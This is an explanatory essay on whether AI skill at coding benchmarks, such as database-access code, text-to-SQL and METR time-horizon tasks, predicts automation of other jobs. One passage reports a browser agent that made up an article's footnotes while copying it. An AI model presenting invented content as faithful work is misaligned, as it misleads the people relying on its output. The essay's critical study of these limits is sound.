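# Extrapolating from Narrow Coding Benchmarks to General Task Automation

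## The inference from one coding task to all tasks

Artificial intelligence has advanced further in software engineering than in any other profession. Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, write routine code well, and forecasters often take this as a sign that AI will soon do every other kind of work. They reason that people need years to learn programming and AI now does much of it, so law, accounting and medicine should follow. *A.I. Isn’t Coming for Every White-Collar Job. At Least Not Yet* (Metz, 2026) describes a Wall Street sell-off in early February 2026 by investors who expected code generators to undermine established software companies, and a wider worry that similar systems would soon replace other office workers.

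Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, made this inference that same month in *Something big is happening in AI* (2026). He wrote that he now describes an application in plain English, walks away for four hours and comes back to find it finished. He argued that everyone else is about to have the same experience, within one to five years by the estimates of the people building these systems, and named law, finance, medicine, accounting and customer service among the fields that would be affected. Vredenburgh and Wong (2026), in *Will AI replace coders*, object that arguments of this kind jump from what a model can do to its effect on work, and from coding jobs to jobs in general. Both jumps contain smaller ones, which are easier to see in a single task.

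### Database-access code

Most business applications keep their records in a database, a set of tables that look much like spreadsheets. A shop might have a table of customers, with one row per customer and columns for customer number, name and email address. The shop's program needs code to create, read, update and delete rows in that table. Programmers call this code boilerplate, because every such application needs it and it barely changes from one table to the next.

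What goes in is a description of the table and a sentence asking for the four operations. What comes out is four short functions, named blocks of code that the rest of the program can call. The one that changes an email address might look like this in Python, a common programming language:

```python
def update_email(conn, customer_id, new_email):
    conn.execute("UPDATE customers SET email = ? WHERE id = ?",
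                 (new_email, customer_id))
    conn.commit()
```

The text in quotation marks is an instruction to the database, the question marks stand for the values to fill in, and the last line saves the change. For a table of orders, a programmer writes the same code with different names.

Several things make this easy for a model. Public code contains a huge number of examples. The pattern hardly varies, and the description of the table determines most of the code, so a short request leaves little room for misunderstanding. The code is also quick to check by adding a customer, looking the customer up and seeing whether the two records match. The developer Simon Willison was referring to this ease of checking when he told the *New York Times Magazine* that "programmers have it easy". They can have an agent (an AI model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a terminal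 or a browser) run its own code and find out whether it works.

The pattern is so fixed that programmers automated it long before language models. In *Replacing developers with GPUs* (2025), Oren Eini, who runs the database company RavenDB and blogs as Ayende Rahien, recalls a template tool from about 25 years ago that read the layout of a database and generated the entire data-access layer. Nobody saw that tool as a step towards automating unrelated work such as accountancy, so success on this task alone is weak evidence of general ability. A language model's ability to do the task from a plain English request, and to do many other tasks as well, is better evidence.

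### Eini's demonstration applications

Eini's August 2025 post is mostly about his company's experience using AI for larger pieces of work. He needed applications to demonstrate a new database feature. An earlier demonstration of this sort had taken a few weeks and cost a couple of thousand dollars. This time he built three applications in about a day, for less than the price of his coffee. Each had 1,500 to 3,000 lines of AI-written code and fewer than 100 lines of his own.

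He was delighted with the result but said it "isn't something I can safely generalize to other tasks", because a demonstration only has to work. Nobody maintains it afterwards or cares how fast it runs or whether a blind user can navigate it, and he could accept more than 10,000 lines without reading them. Those things did matter when changes in RavenDB's client software had to be carried from one programming language to another. The model did most of that work, but a developer still had to supply the last 10% to 15%. The job had a clear specification and a set of tests, so it should have suited a model almost as well as the demonstrations did.

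Eight months later, in *Agents, Code Reviews, and the Bottleneck Shift, Oh My!* (2026), Eini reported that his team had used Claude to build a feature for RavenDB itself, an 18-year-old product, in two days instead of an estimated month. A second feature, estimated at three months, took about a week. This was production software, the kind of work to which he had earlier declined to generalise. However, the time savings rest on one company's estimates, and the team had picked features that stood fairly well apart from the rest of the system. Eini also read 30,000 lines of code. In a later post, he described giving Claude a batch of tests that failed only once in many thousands of runs, with no guidance beyond an instruction to fix them. A few hours later he had some real fixes and some bad ones, for work he reckoned would have taken a developer a week or two.

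In late 2026, coding agents often finish work that would take a skilled developer a day or more, and developers routinely give them such work. People agree that AI can code, but they disagree about how much follows from that.

### Four steps from a score to a job

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets researchers compare models. To conclude from a benchmark score on database code that accountants will lose their jobs, one has to generalize from the benchmark to the same task in practice, then to other software work, then to other kinds of work, and finally to whole jobs.

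Extrapolating from a benchmark to practice requires external validity, the degree to which a test result holds outside the conditions of the test. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies psychologists' terms for this problem to AI benchmarks, which need ecological validity (relevance to real settings) and predictive validity (success in predicting later performance). For database code, the conditions that made it pass the test must also be present when a company runs it. In *Safe by Accident*, Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026) found a case where they often are not. They asked ten models for 24 everyday functions of the kind a company runs on its server, and 85% of the answers to a plain request worked. One function refunds an order by adding credit to the customer's account and then marking the order as refunded. Suppose the server crashes between those two steps and an operator runs the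 job again. Under the default setting of Python's built-in library for SQLite, a widely used database, the customer gets one refund because the library groups the two changes and discards both if the second never happens. Under autocommit, an equally mainstream setting that saves each change immediately, the customer gets two refunds.

The researchers simulated such crashes just before every change the code made. Of the database code that never left half-finished data under the default setting, 54% left some under autocommit. The share ranged from 26% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 77% for a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. All of this code ran correctly in both settings as long as nothing crashed, so it would have passed an ordinary test. The failure does not show that the stronger models lack the skill, though. When the request mentioned crashes, the share of working code that was unsafe under the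 default setting fell to 6% for the four models the researchers used through commercial services, and those models repaired nearly all the faulty code they were given. The original request lacked a sentence about crashes, and in practice somebody has to know to include one.

The next step extends the inference beyond a task family, a group of tasks that require similar skills and are judged in similar ways. Writing database-access functions, for example, belongs to a different family from designing a whole service. Success on the small tasks carries over to larger work only if that work consists entirely of those tasks or the model also has the other skills it requires. *BackendForge* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents written specifications for 56 complete backend services, the part of an application that stores data and enforces rules out of the user's sight, and counted a service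 as a success only if it passed every test. GPT-5.5, which finished first, succeeded on 55.4% of them under an initial set of tests and on 28.6% after the researchers added checks for cases the initial set missed. Models had trouble keeping data consistent, stopping one user from reaching another's records, and handling operations with several stages more often than they omitted functions or made syntax errors.

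Some of that drop occurs because each additional operation is another chance for an error. The services average about 42 operations each. If a model got each operation right 97% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would complete about 28% of the services without a fault (0.97^42). Real errors cluster, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows how a model can be very reliable on single operations and still fail on most services. The figures describe models from mid-2026, and small gains in reliability per operation would raise them quickly. At 99% per operation, the same calculation gives 66%.

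The argument from software to other kinds of work depends on transfer, meaning that training or progress on one family of tasks improves performance on another. Suppose a company trains a model on a million database exercises. This will improve the model's lease drafting only if it strengthens something both tasks use, such as following a long specification or noticing a mistake. Miessler argues in *Coding is a Meta-Task* that it does, because code is a structured kind of problem solving, and a model that improves at it improves at all kinds of problems at once. If he is right, extra training on code alone should improve lease drafting. Otherwise, the company has to train on leases directly, which requires leases, lawyers and some way of scoring the results, and a lease can't be tested by running it, as code can. The company also needs enough incentive to do this. Epoch AI's *How close is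 AI to taking my job?* (2026) compares about 1.7 million American software engineering jobs, at a median salary of $133,000, with about 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000, which makes the wage bill for software around nine times as large.

Automating a task means AI does one piece of work without help, while automating a job means AI does everything the job requires. A developer who writes database code also decides what the tables should hold, finds out what the sales team meant by "active customer", and is responsible when records go missing. The essay *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* divides such work into deciding, executing and delivering, and argues that AI has shortened only the executing. It cites a 2019 review in which coding took between 9% and 61% of developers' time, depending on the study. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that Eini also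 invokes, can be used to calculate how much faster coding could speed up the whole job. If coding takes a share *s* of the working time and AI makes it instantaneous, the job goes faster by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), which is 1.1 at 9% and about 2.6 at 61%.

To automate a job, then, AI must also take over the rest of the work, including tasks that nobody recognized as separate until the others were automated. Epoch AI warns that, for this reason, forecasts that assume "job X is just doing Y" will predict automation too early. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers* makes the stronger prediction that better models alone will never remove the outer two parts. This is harder to accept because part of the argument depends on societies choosing to keep people accountable, and they could choose otherwise.

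The inference works only if all four steps hold, so someone who gives each step an 80% chance, granted the steps before it, should give all four together about 41%. The conclusion could still be true if a step fails. For example, AI might become good at accountancy because companies train it on accountancy, in which case the relevant evidence is how well it does accounting work.

### Levels, rates and causes

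Arguments about coding and other work also go wrong because people defend one claim with evidence for another. One claim is about levels of ability: a model that writes good database code today is also good today at reviewing contracts or booking travel. Researchers encourage this claim when they report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities, a habit that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) criticises. Testing the claim requires comparing how models score across many kinds of work at the same date, and there are plain counterexamples. In February 2026 a writer at Epoch AI asked agents to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack, which takes a person about two hours of tedious copying. Claude, working in a browser, resorted to reading the document one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT's browser agent moved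 the main text but made up the footnotes. Two months later, Eini reported doing a month's programming with Claude in two days.

None of this rules out the claim that other abilities lag behind coding but improve at a similar pace. In an interview published as *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), Shumer put a current model at "level 50" in code and "level 20" in law, and guessed that the next would reach 100 and 50. He made up the numbers to illustrate a lag of about a year. To test the claim, someone has to measure progress in law separately, for instance by the length of task a model can finish, and compare that trend with the one in coding, because even a very high coding score doesn't show how fast other abilities are improving.

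The remaining claim is that coding ability will itself cause automation elsewhere. This could happen even if coding models stay poor at the other work. A model that cannot judge a difficult insurance claim may still write a program that settles the routine ones by fixed rules, and a model that speeds up AI research may help to build a successor that can judge the difficult ones. Whether it does happen depends on whether a shortage of software was what held automation back, much more than on whether coding scores and insurance scores rise together. Eini expects that as six months of coding shrinks towards six hours, the expensive parts will become understanding the problem, breaking it into pieces and reviewing the results. The insurer would get its program almost for free, but would still have to decide which claims are routine.

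## Theoretical arguments for and against the inference

People argued about this inference long before any program could write a database function from a plain English request. Older critics questioned whether success at a narrow task is progress towards general ability. Recent critics mostly accept that it can be, but give specific reasons why code may be a poor guide to other work.

### The first-step objection

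In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought such forecasts committed a "first-step fallacy", a term he borrowed from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. In his view, researchers assumed that their early programs were on a continuum with full AI, so that any improvement, however small, counted as progress towards it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon. Climbing does bring the monkey slightly closer, but better climbing will never get it there, so its height in the tree can't be used to predict when it will arrive.

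Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, describes four fallacies that she thinks make AI forecasts overconfident. The first is assuming that an impressive result in a narrow area brings the whole field closer to general AI. Her examples are IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, each of which somebody announced as a step towards something much bigger. The objection holds only if general AI faces an obstacle that the narrow task doesn't involve. Dreyfus and Mitchell both think this obstacle is common sense, the everyday knowledge that people use without noticing.

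*The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) recounts how Dreyfus saw signs of stagnation in language translation, game playing, pattern recognition and problem solving, all of which computers now do well. But he also wrote that translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer from those of his day, and the programs that eventually succeeded were neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, which had little in common with the hand-written rules he was criticising. The earlier programs did stagnate, but their stagnation was a poor guide to what later ones would do.

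Mitchell's three examples have also diverged since 2021. Deep Blue led to better chess programs and not much else, and Watson did badly outside its demonstrations. GPT-3's successors write software and do many other tasks. Anyone who applied the objection to all three would have been right about Deep Blue and Watson but wrong about GPT-3, and nothing in the objection would have helped them distinguish the cases.

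Extrapolation also need not assume a continuum, because one thing can predict another without being an early stage of it. Adam Scholl's essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* compares forecasting transformative AI from simple software tasks to forecasting the moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records. Yet Scholl grants that scores on Raven's Matrices, a test of abstract pattern puzzles, correlate with abilities that look nothing like those puzzles. A commenter replied that his complaint would apply equally to scaling laws, the regularities that relate a model's size and training to its errors. Nobody has derived scaling laws from first principles either, but they are still predictive. Whether coding scores are a useful indicator of this kind is an empirical question that depends on how they have moved with scores on other work.

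### Chess engines and general models

People could see at the time that GPT-3 differed from Deep Blue, which could only play chess. The AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu used chess to question a newer method of extrapolation. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that the 50% time horizon of the best models was doubling about every seven months. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR's tasks came mostly from software. Besiroglu pointed out that the same analysis applied to chess would have given computers of the early 1990s a horizon of hours or even days (Ho, 2025, *Where's my ten minute AGI?*). Somebody who applied that figure to tasks in general would have wrongly expected those computers to do a day's office work.

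Ho admits that the conversion from chess ratings to time horizons is speculative. For modern engines it gives horizons of decades, and nobody knows how well a person would play with decades to think. But the example doesn't depend on exact figures. It is also less far-fetched given that some researchers once saw chess as highly relevant to general AI and targeted it for that reason, much as people target software now.

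Defenders of the inference reply that a chess engine is built for one game, while a single language model can write database code, draft a lease and answer a customer. Training the model on code might also improve the leases it drafts, whereas a better search method for Deep Blue could not have helped it draft one. The chess example shows that a long time horizon in one task family does not imply a long one everywhere, but it leaves open how well a general model's success in one family predicts its success in others.

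The fact that one model can do many kinds of task may still be weaker support for the inference than it seems, because its developers may have trained those skills separately. In that case, strong coding performance need not imply strong performance on other tasks. In Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), six models attempted tasks from the organisation's own work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capabilities. Researchers can estimate how closely models' skills are related by looking for a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in models' scores across many tests. Such estimates test the inference more directly than any comparison with chess.

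### Moravec's paradox

The popular version of the inference ranks tasks by how long people take to learn them. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a reason to distrust this ranking in 1988, when he wrote that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He explained that seeing and moving had evolved over a billion years and abstract reasoning over very little time, so reasoning feels hard because people are bad at it.

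Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, uses the paradox to forecast which tasks AI will automate early. He looks for skills that natural selection has had little time or reason to improve, and for which a model can train on far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. Software engineering, writing novels and composing music meet both criteria. Erdil adds the abstract parts of mathematics and science, where he thinks developers can get around a shortage of good data. He expects the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later because it requires dexterity. He suggests treating a wide gap between typical and outstanding performers with the same training as a rough sign that evolution never optimised the skill.

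If Erdil is right, AI's success at code was to be expected, and the inference from it is reasonable for other desk work with plenty of training data but weak for plumbing.

But the paradox rests on weak evidence. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a 2026 essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, points out that nobody has tested it. A test would need a sample of tasks of every kind, with ratings of how hard each one is for people and for machines. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them, mostly those that are easy for one and hard for the other. They rarely mention measuring the brightness of an image, which is easy for both, or predicting a hit song, which is hard for both. Leaving out those two groups produces a negative correlation between human and machine difficulty, whatever the relationship is across all tasks. Computer vision was a standard example of the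 paradox until deep learning produced a breakthrough around 2012.

Narayanan's criticism doesn't strengthen the popular argument, since ranking tasks by how long people take to learn them has no better support than Moravec's ranking. He suspects it matters more whether a domain is closed, with fixed rules and immediate feedback like chess, or open, like law.

### Code as training material

Immediate feedback matters because companies now train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, gives three requirements: the model must be able to start a new attempt, it must be able to make many of them, and an automatic process must reward each one. The function that changes a customer's email address meets all three. A script can restore the test database in a moment, run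 a thousand versions of the function and reward those that put the right address in the right row. Drafting leases meets the first two requirements but not the third, because somebody has to judge the drafts, and a badly worded clause may cause no trouble until the landlord and tenant have a dispute years later.

Karpathy concludes that AI will improve quickly at tasks that can be checked automatically, while progress on the rest depends on imitation or on skills generalising from other tasks. He uses this to explain the jaggedness of AI, its uneven ability across tasks that people find similarly hard. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Training is easiest when everyone agrees on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks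 the answer's quality, and answers can be ranked as well as passed or failed.

As evidence, Wei observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have solved most of them. He also says that almost every popular benchmark of the past ten years meets the first four of his conditions. That leaves hardly anything to compare them with, so the record can't show that tasks without these properties improve more slowly. The mechanism is more convincing than this evidence. Toner explains in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that if people have to grade every attempt, the model gets only as many attempts as the company can pay graders for. With automatic grading, the limit is mainly computing power. Toner also distinguishes between having a definite answer and being easy to check. Whether a chemical reaction will produce a given substance has a definite answer, but someone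 must run the experiment to find out. A poem that has to fit certain constraints has no single right answer, but checking the constraints is easy.

One reply to the verifiability argument is that people can build checks where none existed. Competition mathematics became easy to mark once somebody had written the answer key, as code did once somebody had written the tests. Language models can also grade work that they could not produce, although Toner warns that nothing guarantees their grades track what the user cares about. In *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, almost every attempt to reproduce an experiment failed until GPT-5, but the number of requirements met, out of 14, rose steadily from GPT-3.5 onwards. In 2023 the task would have looked unsuitable for automatic rewards, because the attempts were all so bad that a checker could barely tell them apart.

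This reply is stronger for some kinds of work than for others. A commenter on *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* expects AI to automate tasks that are merely expensive to verify much sooner than the other hard-to-verify kinds. A company can pay lawyers to grade leases, but a bad clause may take ten years to do its damage, and money can't shorten that wait. Automatic checks also miss some qualities of code. The refund function that paid customers twice after a crash would have passed an ordinary test, so training against ordinary tests would have rewarded it.

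### Skills that carry over

The other reply is that a model trained on code learns skills that are useful outside coding. Writing a large program involves planning, using tools, noticing errors and finding their causes. An accountant whose books don't balance does much the same. Toner thinks that models learned to go back after a mistake and to break a problem into smaller parts, two very general tactics, from training heavy in mathematics and code. If so, a company could train a model on tasks that are easy to check and get some improvement in its work on leases without training it on them.

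It is uncertain how much training on coding would help in other domains. In a discussion titled *Is there a ‘generalization barrier’ between easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify tasks*, one participant guesses that a model needs 3 to 10 times as many training examples from outside a domain to get the same effect as examples from inside it. On that guess, a million coding exercises would help as much in another domain as about 100,000 to 330,000 of that domain's own exercises, which would be worthwhile if those exercises were expensive to mark. But the guess was about closely related tasks, such as solving olympiad problems and judging which of two proofs is clearer. Leases and databases are less closely related, and the participant did not expect the ratio to stay constant as training continued.

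Shared skills also help only until something else becomes the bottleneck. Suppose an office task requires a sound plan and an accurate reading of a cluttered screen, and that failures in the two are independent. A model that has a 95% chance of planning well and a 30% chance of reading the screen correctly succeeds about 28% of the time. If training on code raises the planning figure to 99%, success rises to about 30%. The same improvement would help much more if the model could already read the screen.

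A model can sometimes write code to do a task that a person would do on screen. For example, an accountant might compare a bank statement with the company's ledger by eye. A model could instead write a short program that loads both files, pairs the entries with matching dates and amounts, and lists the rest, so it wouldn't need to be good at clicking through spreadsheets. Much computer work is like this, because the information is already in files and the steps follow rules.

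Scholl's essay answers the broad version of this argument well. In principle a computer can carry out any thinking that a brain can, so "computer tasks" include practically every cognitive task. But a program that could do a job isn't necessarily easy to write. In the bank example, the program finds the unmatched payments in a second, but somebody must still decide whether a payment of £4,980 settles an invoice for £5,000, and may have to phone the customer. Recasting work as code moves the difficulty into specifying the rules, so it helps a lot when the rules are simple but almost not at all when working them out was the job.

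### Ho's ten-minute tasks

Ho's essay begins from the observation that in May 2025 AI was good at only some kinds of short tasks. If coding skill carried over as well as defenders of the inference hope, it should have been good at all of them. The best models then had a 50% time horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks, yet people were still writing their own emails, most of which take less than an hour. Ho gives three main reasons: horizons vary between domains, real work needs higher reliability, and models lack context.

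Ho found large differences between domains even within computer work. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use, people took a median of about 112 seconds per task and succeeded on roughly 73% of tasks, while the best AI systems succeeded on a little over 40%. Ho expected this gap to close quickly, with AI scores above 85% by the end of 2025, but he objected to applying one domain's time horizon to the others.

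On reliability, he considers what happens when a 50% failure rate is too high. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are 1 to 1 at 50% and 4 to 1 at 80%. In METR's data, the horizon for 80% success was about a quarter of the horizon for 50%, so the horizon shrank by about the same factor as the odds grew. If the same relation holds up to 99% success, where the odds are 99 to 1, a one-hour horizon at 50% shrinks to 1/99 of an hour, or about 36 seconds.

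The extrapolation is shaky. METR (2026) estimates that properly measuring a 99% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones among them. Human experts in METR's study also completed only about half of the one-hour tasks, although some gave up out of boredom or because the payment scheme encouraged them to move on. Unreliability is less of a problem in coding than in other work because, when tests can reveal a failure, the user can run the model again. Three independent attempts with a 50% success rate give an 87.5% chance of at least one success. An email has no such test, and its author finds out that it was wrong when the recipient writes back, so the same success rate is less useful for work that is harder to check.

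Context is the hardest of the three to fix. Ho reviewed emails he had received, including one about a possible job and one following up a conversation over lunch. A model could have written fluent replies, but it would have had no record of that conversation or of which opportunities Ho wanted. Giving a model access to his calendar would be easy, but full automation might require people to record much of their working lives, which would raise privacy concerns.

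Software work also involves hidden context. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* (tuesdaybornwhale) cites an experiment that METR ran on real issues from its own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code, and the models' performance fitted METR's other results only when compared with the contractors' performance. Benchmarks remove most of this context so that a newcomer can attempt the task. Coding benchmarks therefore differ from coding jobs in how much hidden context they involve, just as coding differs from email.

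Ho writes mostly about how capable AI is at a given date. He accepts that METR found exponential improvement on software-like tasks, and he puts more weight on the doubling time than on the current horizon. Someone who thinks AI's ability at other work lags its ability at coding by only a few years can agree with nearly everything in his essay.

### A model with family effects

A little algebra helps to separate what success in one task family can establish from what it can't. Suppose that, for any model and any task,

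log-odds of success = general ability + family effect − difficulty

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so a 50% chance of success is 0 and a 95% chance is about 2.94. A model's general ability helps it equally in every family of tasks. The family effect is how much better or worse the model does in one family than its general ability would suggest. For code, this effect would include the benefit of abundant examples and automatic checks.

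Suppose two models each succeed at 95% of database tasks with a difficulty of 2.06. The first has a general ability of 5 and no advantage in code, while the second has a general ability of 2 and a family effect of 3 for code. Their coding scores are identical because 5 + 0 − 2.06 and 2 + 3 − 2.06 both equal 2.94. On equally difficult tasks from a family where neither has an advantage, the first still succeeds 95% of the time, but the second succeeds about 49% of the time.

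More coding data cannot separate general ability from the family effect for code. Within one family, the two always appear as a sum, so adding any amount to one and subtracting it from the other leaves every prediction unchanged. Coding data also cannot be used to estimate the spread of family effects, since one family gives only one value. Trends have the same problem, because a rise in coding scores may come from general ability, the family effect for code, or both. If companies are training hard on code because it is easy to check, some of the rise is probably specific to code.

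Suppose a model scores 95% in family A, and the difference between two families' effects has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 log-odds units. For an equally difficult task in family B, the 95% range is 2.94 ± 3.92 log-odds units, or a success rate of about 27% to 99.9%. The model would score below 50% in about 7% of such families and below 80% in about 22%. Testing it on a thousand tasks from family A would estimate its score there to within 1.4 percentage points but leave the range for family B practically as wide as before. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the range would be only 88% to 98%, and the inference from code would be quite safe.

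The value of 2 is illustrative, but measurements from several domains suggest that it isn't too large. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. If the odds of success are inversely proportional to task length, as in Ho's calculation, that is a difference of 3.7 to 4.6 log-odds units. A model that completed 95% of software tasks of a given length would complete between 16% and 32% of visual tasks that take people the same time. By contrast, the horizons for scientific questions, contest mathematics and software were within a few times of one another. Family effects may therefore be small among tasks that use only text and symbols, but large when a task requires sight.

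METR also found that visual computer use was improving at a similar rate to software. In the model, this means the family effect stays roughly constant while general ability grows, so computer use trails software by a roughly fixed delay. A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about two years at one doubling every four months. Self-driving improved more slowly, at around 0.6 doublings a year, so a constant gap isn't a safe assumption for every family.

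The model's weakest part is its notion of "equally difficult" tasks. Researchers usually measure difficulty by how long a task takes people, and Scholl doubts that this measure is comparable across different kinds of work. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it would be odd to call the voyage three-fifths as hard. Any such mismatch becomes part of the family effect and makes it more variable.

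### Choosing the family after seeing the results

The calculation so far has treated family A as randomly chosen, but people cite code because AI does well at it. Suppose there are ten families with independent, normally distributed effects, and the standard deviation of the difference between any two is still 2. On average, the best of the ten will be about 2.4 log-odds units above the others. If that best family is the one that scored 95%, the central estimate for an equally difficult task in another family falls from 95% to about 63%.

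This correction would be too large if people had chosen code for other reasons before they knew how well models would do at it. To some extent they did, since software is a big, well-paid industry and AI companies employ many programmers. But benchmark makers select tasks too. METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't yet do but may manage in a year or two, and that this may introduce bias despite its efforts to be fair to both people and models. Scholl describes a more general bias. A benchmark needs a precise way to recognise success, and a company can train against that criterion, so the tasks that are easiest to measure are often the ones AI has become unusually good at. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, most benchmarking has covered fairly narrow tasks such as fixing bugs, solving mathematics problems and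 writing reports.

Sceptics can make the same mistake. Someone who collects amusing recent AI failures has also chosen the task families after seeing the results, and will underestimate how well AI performs on the others.

### From faster coding to a faster job

Even if we knew every family effect exactly, we still wouldn't know how much a whole job speeds up. Amdahl's law also covers coding that becomes *k* times faster instead of instantaneous. The job then becomes 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*) times faster, where *s* is again coding's share of the working time. If coding takes 30% of the time and becomes ten times faster, the job takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 of its original time, so it is about 1.37 times faster. Making coding a hundred times faster raises this only to 1.42. Making coding ten times faster and doubling the speed of the other 70% would give 2.6.

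The developer James Bennett makes a similar argument in *Let's talk about LLMs*. He cites a scheduling rule from the software engineer Fred Brooks, who suggested that five-sixths of the time on a software task goes to things other than coding. By that rule, instant coding would make the work at most 1.2 times faster. Bennett also quotes the head of the software company Tailscale, who describes a case where Claude writes code in 3 minutes instead of 30 but a colleague still needs 5 hours to review it, so the total time falls from 330 minutes to 303.

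These calculations assume that AI speeds up only the writing of code, but current agents also plan, run tests and diagnose failures, which Brooks would have counted among the other five-sixths. Eini's team took two days to finish a feature that it had expected to take a month. If that estimate was reasonable, most of the non-coding work must have shrunk too. The share *s* is therefore larger than the share of time developers used to spend writing code, and it grows as agents take on more of the surrounding work.

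Faster production can also create work. If an extra round of checking takes 10% of the original job's time, the speed-up of 1.37 falls to about 1.2. MIT Sloan's account of the paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes developers who can no longer audit all the code their systems produce and often ship it anyway. METR expects a similar problem as time horizons grow, because an AI that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways. Each intervention will then take longer, so doubling the time horizon will not double the amount of automation.

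## Evidence within software: from passing tests to usable code

The first two steps of the inference concern only software. Extrapolation should be easiest here because the models, programming languages and most of the users stay the same.

### From small databases to company databases

Text-to-SQL means turning a question in plain English into SQL, the language of the database instruction in the email example. If a shop owner asks how many customers have ordered since March, the model should write a few lines that match the customer and order tables and count the result. Spider 1.0, a benchmark Yale researchers released in 2018, contains questions roughly like this. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 86.6% of them correctly.

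*Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a second benchmark, built from 632 problems that arise in real companies' databases. GPT-4o solved 10.1% of them, and the more advanced o1-preview solved 17.1%.

The shop's customer table had three columns, but a database in Spider 2.0 often has more than a thousand, so a model must first find the one that holds the date of an order, and several may look right. Each database service has its own dialect of SQL. Solutions often need several queries and more than 100 lines. Some problems also depend on information outside the tables. For example, a company's definition of an "active customer" might be in a separate document. According to Lei's (2024) slides on the benchmark, scores dropped when a problem required such documents.

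In log-odds units, the fall from 86.6% to 10.1% is about 4.1, as large as the difference METR found between software and visual computer use. But the problems here were longer as well as different, so the whole fall can't be attributed to a family effect. Whatever the cause, someone who used the Spider 1.0 score in 2024 to estimate how well models could query a company's database would have been wrong by a factor of eight.

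Scores then rose very fast, and by May 2026 the best system on the leaderboard of XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* had reached 90.31%. The lab withdrew the original setting in May 2025, so this score is for Spider 2.0-Snow, a version with 547 problems and well-prepared documentation. The change of version explains only a little of the rise, since o1-preview scores 23.58% on Snow with the lab's basic agent.

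Much of the improvement came from the software that developers built around the models. DeepSeek-R1 scores 10.55% with the lab's agent but 63.80% with a system that a university group designed for text-to-SQL, and the same change raises Claude 4 Sonnet from 25.78% to 61.43%. So the models could already do far more of this work than the first scores suggested, but they needed a good deal of engineering to do it, and most of that engineering doesn't help with other tasks.

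There are also reasons to distrust the 90%. The lab published the expected answers in December 2024, so developers can tune their systems to them. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 62.8% of the benchmark's annotations, the material that people prepared for posing and marking each problem. If that rate holds for all 547 problems, the top system must have been marked correct on at least 53% of them despite an error in the annotation (62.8% minus the 9.7% it failed). Some of those errors are probably harmless. But where the expected answer is wrong, a system can score only by giving a wrong answer, which a company would not want. When the researchers corrected BIRD, another text-to-SQL benchmark, scores changed by between −7% and +31%, and some systems moved nine places in the ranking.

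### Eighteen tasks, marked twice

Company databases are harder than practice ones, which may be the only reason scores on them are lower. METR's August 2025 *Research Update* avoids this problem by scoring the same work in two ways. METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, 18 issues (requests to fix or add something) from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours per issue, with an average of 1.3 hours.

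METR first used algorithmic scoring, which automatically checked whether the agent's code passed the tests written by the developer who had originally done the job. The agent, which never saw those tests, passed them 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. For holistic scoring, METR's staff then read 15 of the attempts and found none that a maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into a project, could accept as it stood.

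Four of the 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three broke the project's formatting rules. Two had other faults, such as being verbose or brittle, and one did not work properly.

One of the 18 issues, for example, called for a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji, since a single emoji can consist of several characters. The human developer counted the emoji with a function that the project already had. The agent wrote its own function to find the boundaries and added input checks that the human version didn't include. Maintainers have to look after every extra function for years.

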